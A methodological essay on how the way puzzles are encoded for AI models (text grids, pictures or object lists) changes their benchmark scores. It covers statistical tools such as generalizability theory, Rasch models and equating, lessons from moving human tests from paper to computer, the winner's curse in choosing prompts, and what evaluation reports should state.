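Changing from text grids to pictures raised the score by 34 points in the official harness, as Banwait's theory would predict. But when Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished harness, the score was comparable and the model took only slightly more actions. The encoding therefore mattered much less in the better harness.

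Some of the 34 points could come from better memory. A board takes about 4,000 tokens as a text grid but about 308 as a picture, so a model with limited context may be able to keep more past boards as pictures. A tester could check this by allowing the same number of past boards in both encodings.

Memory is probably not the whole explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with text grids in OpenAI's harness, and 65.82% with pictures in Han and colleagues' most similar setup. Han and colleagues allowed the model more actions and time, but that change had added only about four points. So pictures probably made the boards easier to understand, until the model had enough other help to manage without them.

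### Where to draw the line

To separate the two failures cleanly, someone has to describe the picture fully before knowing which details matter, which is often impossible. In the puzzle where a red square turns out to be two columns, the right description depends on the rule. Similarly, Han and colleagues store every picture because a detail that seems irrelevant at first may matter many turns later. Reopening and enlarging old pictures added 24 points, but that gain has no single cause, because the model has to remember that a picture exists, reason about where to look, and then perceive what is there.

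*Think Visually, Reason Textually* also suggests that perception and reasoning are intertwined, because the encoding that worked best for finding a rule was not the best for applying it. A single "perception" score would hide this difference.

A tester can still choose a line between perception and reasoning and state it. The one in Banwait's system is sensible because it puts facts that a program can compute from a single board, such as colours and distances, on one side, and guesses that need an action to test, such as which object is the player, on the other. The tester can count only the computed facts as perception and ask the model about them directly, using the same boards as the test. If grouping cells into objects is part of the puzzle, the facts should include the colour of each cell but not a list of objects.

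The tester can then give the same puzzles with different kinds of help. These scores are invented:

| Help given | Score |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 30% |
| Picture and exact cell colours | 55% |
| Picture and the rule | 35% |
| Picture, exact cell colours and the rule | 90% |

Here the cell colours add 25 points when the model has to find the rule itself and 55 points when it already has the rule. The rule adds 5 points without the colours and 35 with them. The benefit of fixing one problem depends on whether the other remains, so it would be misleading to attribute a fixed share of the failures to perception. The tester should publish all four scores.

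## Comparing and reporting scores across encodings

A tester who varies the encoding ends up with several scores for each system, but readers usually want to know which system is better. Take two invented systems that attempted the same puzzles in three encodings, with these scores in per cent:

| System | Text | Images | Object lists | Best | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 85 | 85 | 65.0 | 30 |
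| B | 70 | 60 | 72 | 72 | 67.3 | 60 |

A wins by best score, while B wins by mean and by worst score. These summaries answer different questions:

- The best score estimates what a system can do when someone has found the encoding that suits it. It is useful to a developer who can convert every puzzle before sending it. *State of What Art?* (2024) recommends comparing models by their top-performing prompts when the aim is to build a product.
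- The mean estimates how a system will do if each of the three encodings is equally likely.
- The worst score shows how much can go wrong when users send whatever they have, such as a photo of the puzzle.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, similarly suggests using the mean to describe typical performance and worst-case statistics to assess risk. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union.

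All three summaries depend on which encodings the tester included. If the tester adds a second text layout and both systems score the same on it as on the first, A's mean rises to 68.8 and B's to 68.0, so A now wins by mean as well. An added encoding can never lower a system's best score or raise its worst. If the tester instead decides that the object lists solve part of the puzzle and drops them, B's lead in the mean grows from 2.3 points to 10.

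### Splitting the variation

*Generalizability theory* is a method from psychology for working out how far a score would carry over to other acceptable conditions, such as different raters or questions. Applied to this table, it splits each score into four parts:

```
score = overall mean + system effect + encoding effect + interaction
```

The overall mean is 66.2. A's system effect is −1.2 and B's is +1.2. The encoding effects are +8.8 for text, −21.2 for images and +12.3 for lists. The interaction is whatever is left over:

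| Interaction | Text | Images | Object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6.2 | −13.8 | +7.7 |
| B | −6.2 | +13.8 | −7.7 |

For example, A's text score is 66.2 − 1.2 + 8.8 + 6.2 = 80. Squaring each effect and adding up over the six scores shows how much of the variation comes from each source:

| Source | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System | 8 | 0.4% |
| Encoding | 1,356 | 69.9% |
| Interaction | 576 | 29.7% |

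The encoding effect is the largest, but it does not affect the ranking, because both systems were tested on all three encodings. If images had lowered each system's score by 30 points, the better system would still be ahead. The interaction between system and encoding changes the order, and here it is about 70 times as large as the difference between the systems.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, therefore gives two measures of reliability. In terms of systems and encodings, with *n* encodings in the average, they are:

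```
for ranking:           system variance / (system variance + interaction variance / n)

for absolute scores:   system variance / (system variance + (encoding variance + interaction variance) / n)
```

Both run from 0 to 1, and both are zero for A and B because the gap between the two means is smaller than the interaction alone would usually produce. A leads by 10 points on text, trails by 30 on images and leads by 13 on lists. On average B is 2.3 points ahead, but the standard error is about 14, so the table does not justify any single ranking. If further encodings varied as much as these three, the tester would need about 400 of them to tell a lead of 2.3 points from chance.

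This calculation treats the three encodings as a random sample from a larger collection. That is reasonable for text layouts, which a program can generate by the hundred, but testers don't choose text, images and object lists at random. If the tester cares only about these three, the conclusion is that A is better with text and lists and B is better with images, provided there are enough puzzles to trust each score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, similarly separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions, which has a wider margin of error. Testers should also say whether their claims cover only the encodings they tested or a larger collection.

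Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applied this kind of analysis to real leaderboards. One was Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests models on command-line tasks and has data for 17 models in six harnesses. The interaction between model and harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published margins of error account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and harness, the margins overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlapping margins do not prove that two models are equal, but they are a good reason not to read much into a difference of one place in the ranking.

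The interface doesn't always matter this much. On MMLU exam questions, Messing found that prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score, and most of the rest came from the questions. That figure excludes a fifth prompt, which lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share to 70%. Deciding which formats are acceptable can therefore matter more than the statistical analysis.

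Romanou and colleagues report that harmless changes to the prompt account for up to half of the variance in whether a model's answers are right. This variance is in single answers, and most of it averages out over a whole test. They ran each version of the prompt only once, so the figure includes answers that would have changed even if the prompt had not.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Percentages are awkward to add and subtract, because a system that scores 95% has less room to improve than one that scores 55%. Psychologists often use log-odds instead, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The *many-facet Rasch model* extends a 1960 model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. For right-or-wrong answers in several encodings, it is

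```
log-odds of success = ability − item difficulty − encoding difficulty
```

If a system has an ability of 2.0, the puzzle a difficulty of 0.5 and the encoding a difficulty of 0.3, the log-odds of success are 1.2, or a 77% chance. If the encoding's difficulty rises to 1.3, the chance falls to 55%.

Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, part of a software manual, says that the model adds up its parts, treating each as acting independently. *Dual Optimal* (2026) uses the same additive form to grade language models, with terms for the judge's severity and the marking criterion's difficulty. When such a model fits, a tester can compare systems that took different encodings, because a given encoding lowers every system's log-odds by the same amount.

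It does not fit A and B. For simplicity, suppose all the puzzles are equally hard. A's odds of success are 4 to 1 on text and 3 to 7 on images, so images divide its odds by 9.3. If images also divided B's odds by 9.3, its score would fall from 70% on text to 20% on images, but B scored 60% on images.

The usual fix is to add a term for each combination of system and encoding. A's term for images would be strongly negative, because A does worse with images than its other scores and B's results would predict. The term does not explain why, which might be that A had little practice with pictures or that the service shrank them. When these terms are large, "ability" is only an average over the encodings the tester happened to choose, and it makes more sense to estimate a separate ability for each system in each encoding.

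*The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares a model's ability across languages by assuming that each question has the same difficulty in every language, while each model has a separate ability in each language. Comparing a model's results on the same question in two languages then cancels out the question's difficulty. This works only if translation leaves the question equally hard, just as comparing encodings works only if both versions pose the same task.

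Some psychologists object to adding terms until a model fits. *Rating the Raters* (2026) follows this stricter tradition, which treats a poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the thing being measured, and holds that adjusting the model would hide it. Under either approach, the advice for A and B is to report the encodings separately.

### Measurement invariance

The general condition behind these models is *measurement invariance*. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives William Meredith's 1993 definition, which in the present terms is

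```
P(score | ability, encoding) = P(score | ability)
```

This condition means that test takers of the same ability have the same expected score in every encoding. An encoding that is harder for everyone violates it, but a tester who knows the size of the shift in scores can correct for it. If the shift differs between systems, no single correction works for all of them.

The condition can also fail for individual questions. *Differential item functioning* means that test takers of equal ability have different chances of answering a question correctly depending on their group. Here, the encoding takes the place of the group. Suppose that systems solve a counting puzzle and a copying puzzle 70% of the time each as text, but as images they solve the counting puzzle 65% of the time and the copying puzzle 20% of the time. The average fall of 27.5 points is far from both the 5-point fall on the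 counting puzzle and the 50-point fall on the copying puzzle, and a test with more copying puzzles would show a larger gap.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) gives the same models a benchmark in several languages and compares how the questions rank by difficulty. A tester can do the same with encodings. If the puzzles that are hardest as text are also hardest as pictures, the two versions are more likely to measure the same ability. The check needs a fair number of systems, because results from only A and B can sort the puzzles into just three levels of difficulty, depending on whether both, one or neither solved them.

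### Moving human tests from paper to computer

Psychologists and schools faced the same questions when they moved their tests from paper to computer. The American Psychological Association's 1986 guidelines set two conditions for treating the scores as equivalent. People should rank in nearly the same order on both versions, and the averages and spread of the scores should be about the same, or become so after rescaling. Sawaki (2001), in *Comparability of Conventional and Computerized Tests of Reading in a Second Language*, points out that meeting the second condition doesn't help unless the first is also met. A and B fail the first condition because their order reverses between text and images, so no rescaling could make those scores interchangeable.

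The best-known summary of the evidence is a 1993 meta-analysis by Mead and Drasgow, which combined 159 correlations between paper and computer versions of tests of mental ability. Sawaki gives the main results, corrected for measurement error:

| Kind of test | Correlation between paper and computer |
|---|---|
| Timed power tests, where the difficulty of the questions matters most | 0.97 |
| Speeded tests, where the questions are easy and speed matters most | 0.72 |

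A correlation of 0.97 means that people rank in almost the same order on both versions. At 0.72, scores on one version account for only about half of the variation on the other. But a correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, so a computer test could correlate perfectly with the paper one and still be harder for everybody.

An earlier experiment by Greaud and Green, with 50 college students, suggests why scores on speeded tests differ between paper and computer. Filling in a bubble takes a different movement from pressing a button, and people working on paper have to keep their place among many small items, while the computer showed one at a time. When the score depends mostly on speed, the test also measures how quickly people do these things. The same could happen to a model with a tight limit on its reasoning if one encoding takes more effort to read.

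This contrast doesn't always hold. In 1998, Neuman and Baydoun found high correlations between paper and computer scores on a speeded clerical test. However, *Mene Mene Tekel Upharsin*, a later study of several speed tests, concludes that paper and computer measures of speed are not interchangeable, and attributes the supposed difference between two kinds of mental speed to the mode of testing alone.

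Two smaller studies in Sawaki's review are also relevant to machines. Stone and Lunz studied an exam for medical technologists and found that the difficulty of questions with graphics changed more between paper and computer than that of text-only questions. Picture quality and the size of images and characters seemed to explain the differences. Spray and colleagues let Marines taking a computer test skip questions and go back to change answers, as they could on paper, and found no significant difference in scores. Many computer tests did not allow this, so some apparent effects of the screen may have come from these restrictions.

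The largest recent case is PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD. According to Schools Week, pupils in 57 of the 72 participating countries took it on a computer in 2015, after years of paper tests. The OECD had prepared for the switch with a trial that randomly assigned pupils to paper or computer versions of the same questions.

*Reanalysis of the German PISA Data* reports that in the German part of the trial, the computer version was harder by 0.23 standard deviations in science, 0.14 in mathematics and 0.13 in reading. The effect differed considerably from question to question, so subtracting a constant would not have corrected it. The OECD therefore linked the new scores to the old ones using questions on which the trial had found no significant effect of the computer.

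FFT Education Datalab's *Is PISA still a fair basis for comparison?* (2018) found that this correction reduced the problem, but that differences of about 10 PISA points between the paper and computer groups remained fairly common. According to Tes' *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores*, the OECD replied that the trial was not designed to measure effects for individual countries. Both may be right, because a correction can work on average and still leave some countries with the wrong score, and the trial may have been too small to show which ones.

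### Equating through common items

PISA's correction uses *equating*, which converts scores on one version of a test to the scale of another. If two groups take different tests that share some questions, their scores on the shared questions show how much the groups differ in ability. Any further difference in their scores on the remaining questions reflects a difference in how hard the tests are.

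Testers of machines often don't need to convert scores between encodings, because they can give every system every encoding. They do need to when a benchmark changes its encoding and some old models are no longer available. For example, if a benchmark switches from integer files to pictures, the tester can run several current models on both versions, estimate how much harder the pictures are, and use that estimate to convert the old models' scores.

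The conversion relies on several assumptions:

- Both versions measure the same ability.
- The shared questions are as hard as they were before. If they have leaked into the training data of newer models, they will make those models look too able.
- The encoding costs the old models as much as it costs the models that took both versions.

The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose the tester had only A's text score and used B to work out the conversion. B's odds of a correct answer fall by a factor of 1.56 from text to images. The same fall in A's odds would take its score from 80% on text to 72% on images, but A scored 30% on images. Working out the conversion from several models would show how much it varies, and the tester could include that variation in the margin of error.

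Sawaki also describes a less demanding procedure called *calibrating*, which links tests that measure the same ability but differ in design and reliability. The linked scores are not interchangeable, and testers have to keep checking that the link still holds. Calibrating is the more realistic aim for two encodings of a machine test.

### Estimating scores over many formats

A tester can run three broad encodings in full, but not hundreds of text layouts. FormatSpread looks for the best and worst layouts. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole range of scores instead. Their method, PromptEval, works like this for one model:

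1. Choose a format that has had the fewest answers so far, and pair it with one of the questions that have had the fewest.
2. Run that pair, record whether the answer was right, and repeat until the budget is gone.
3. Fit a Rasch-type model to the results, with one term for the format and one for the question.
4. Use it to predict the missing answers, and combine the predictions with the real answers to estimate a score for each format.

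On MMLU, this method accurately estimated scores for 100 formats using as many answers as running the full test in two. For a test with 1,000 questions, that is 20 answers per format. A score from 20 answers alone would have a standard error of about 10 points, but the method also uses answers from other formats to estimate which questions are easy.

The result is a distribution, which a tester can summarize in several ways. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. These percentiles are also more stable than the best and worst scores.

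PromptEval fits each system separately, so it allows a format's effect to differ between systems. In its basic form, it assumes that a format shifts the difficulty of every question by the same amount in log-odds. That is plausible for a change of punctuation but not for a change from text to pictures, which can affect counting and copying puzzles very differently. PromptEval is therefore best for exploring layouts within one broad encoding.

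If the tester only wants a good estimate of the mean, it is enough to spread the questions over several formats. Suppose a system's score is about 70% and varies between formats with a standard deviation of 5 points. Ignoring interactions between questions and formats, the standard error of the mean is

```
√(question variance / number of questions + format variance / number of formats)

1,000 questions, one format:       √(2.1 + 25)   = 5.2 points
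10,000 questions, one format:      √(0.2 + 25)   = 5.0 points
1,000 questions, ten formats:      √(2.1 + 2.5)  = 2.1 points
```

In the last case, each format gets 100 of the questions, so the test is no longer than the first one. Asking ten times as many questions in a single format hardly helps, because it only gives a more precise score for that format.

Messing found the same problem in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. When a language model with one fixed prompt replaced the voters and judged 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% margin of error contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the margins were wider and contained that average reasonably often.

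Messing recommends a small pilot in which every condition varies, followed by a main test that spends its budget on the largest sources of variance. On MMLU, this meant using as many questions as possible and then adding prompts. With larger budgets, the planned design had roughly half the error of using one prompt. Asking each question three times with the same prompt was the worst use of the money, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the planned design.

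### Choosing the best encoding without inflating the score

The best score also tends to be too high. Even if ten encodings are equally good, one will come out ahead by luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) notes that it affects anyone who picks a prompt and measures its performance on the same data, even if no model was trained.

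For equally good encodings whose errors are independent, *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of the error:

```
overestimate = standard error of one score × m(N)
```

Here m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.5 for ten draws and 2.5 for a hundred. With 200 puzzles and a true score of 70%, each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The best of ten encodings will score about 5 points too high, and the best of a hundred about 8 points too high.

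The error is smaller when every encoding uses the same puzzles, because an easy set then raises all the scores together and doesn't change which is highest. It is also smaller when one encoding is clearly better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for this bias in experiments, found that it is largest with small samples and near-ties. For system A, images score so far below the other encodings that they could not come first by luck. Lists lead text by only 5 points, so luck could affect which of the two scores higher in a short test.

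The bias also favors developers who try more options. Messing cites a case in which Meta tested 27 private variants of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Those variants were different models, not different encodings, but the same bias applies to prompts. A developer who tries 27 prompts and reports the best score will usually beat a developer with an equally good model who tries only one.

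The best remedy is to choose the encoding on one set of puzzles and report the score on another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three sets with no overlap:

- Two to five puzzles for trying things out by hand.
- 70 to 80% of the puzzles for tuning the format and settings.
- 20 to 30% for the reported score, which nobody should look at until the tuning is finished.

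These percentages are only a starting point. A benchmark with 400 puzzles would have about 80 to 120 left for the final score, which gives a standard error of four or five points. A tester choosing between only three encodings would do better to use perhaps 100 puzzles for the choice and keep 300 for the score. The tester could also choose an encoding on one half of the puzzles and score it on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This uses every puzzle, but if the halves lead to different choices, the average describes the search as a whole rather than either encoding.

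When all the puzzles have already been used, a statistical correction can help. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the bias by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and measuring how much the leaders' scores depend on the sample. In a test that ranked models on half of the tasks and checked their scores on the other half, the correction removed most of the winner's bias. *Valuing Winners* found that aggressive corrections can make the winner look worse than it is. Separate puzzles are safer if there are enough of them.

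None of this protects against an encoding that gives away the answer, because such an encoding will score highest on the tuning puzzles and just as well on the other puzzles.

### What to report

Existing standards cover some of the necessary details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to describe the prompts, tools, supporting software and resource limits. But a brief description of the prompts meets its minimum, and "we gave the model each grid as text" would not tell a reader whether the rows had line breaks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks for full logs and the settings actually used in the run, which are more useful when a service resizes images or drops old messages without the tester's knowledge.

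A report on system A's image score could contain the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact input | A PNG file with coloured squares and no grid lines, with one complete example and the program that draws it |
| Resolution | 28 pixels per cell, and the number of image tokens that the service reported |
| Timing | Picture available until the answer, at most 30,000 tokens of reasoning, no limit in seconds |
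| Context kept | A new conversation for each puzzle |
| Tools | None |
| Answer and scoring | Grid of digits, brackets and extra spaces ignored, one attempt |
| Encodings tried | Text, images and object lists, chosen before the test, plus two picture sizes rejected on 50 separate puzzles |
| Score under each | Text 80% ± 3.9, images 30% ± 4.5, lists 85% ± 3.5, on the same 400 puzzles |

The margins in the last row cover only the choice of puzzles. The report should also give the model's version, the company that served it, and the program that made the object lists, because the way it builds them affects the score. Publishing the result for each puzzle in each encoding lets others calculate the interaction or use a different summary.

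If a leaderboard has room for only one score per system, it should print the encoding beside each score, as in "A, 80% (text)", and rank only scores from the same encoding against each other.
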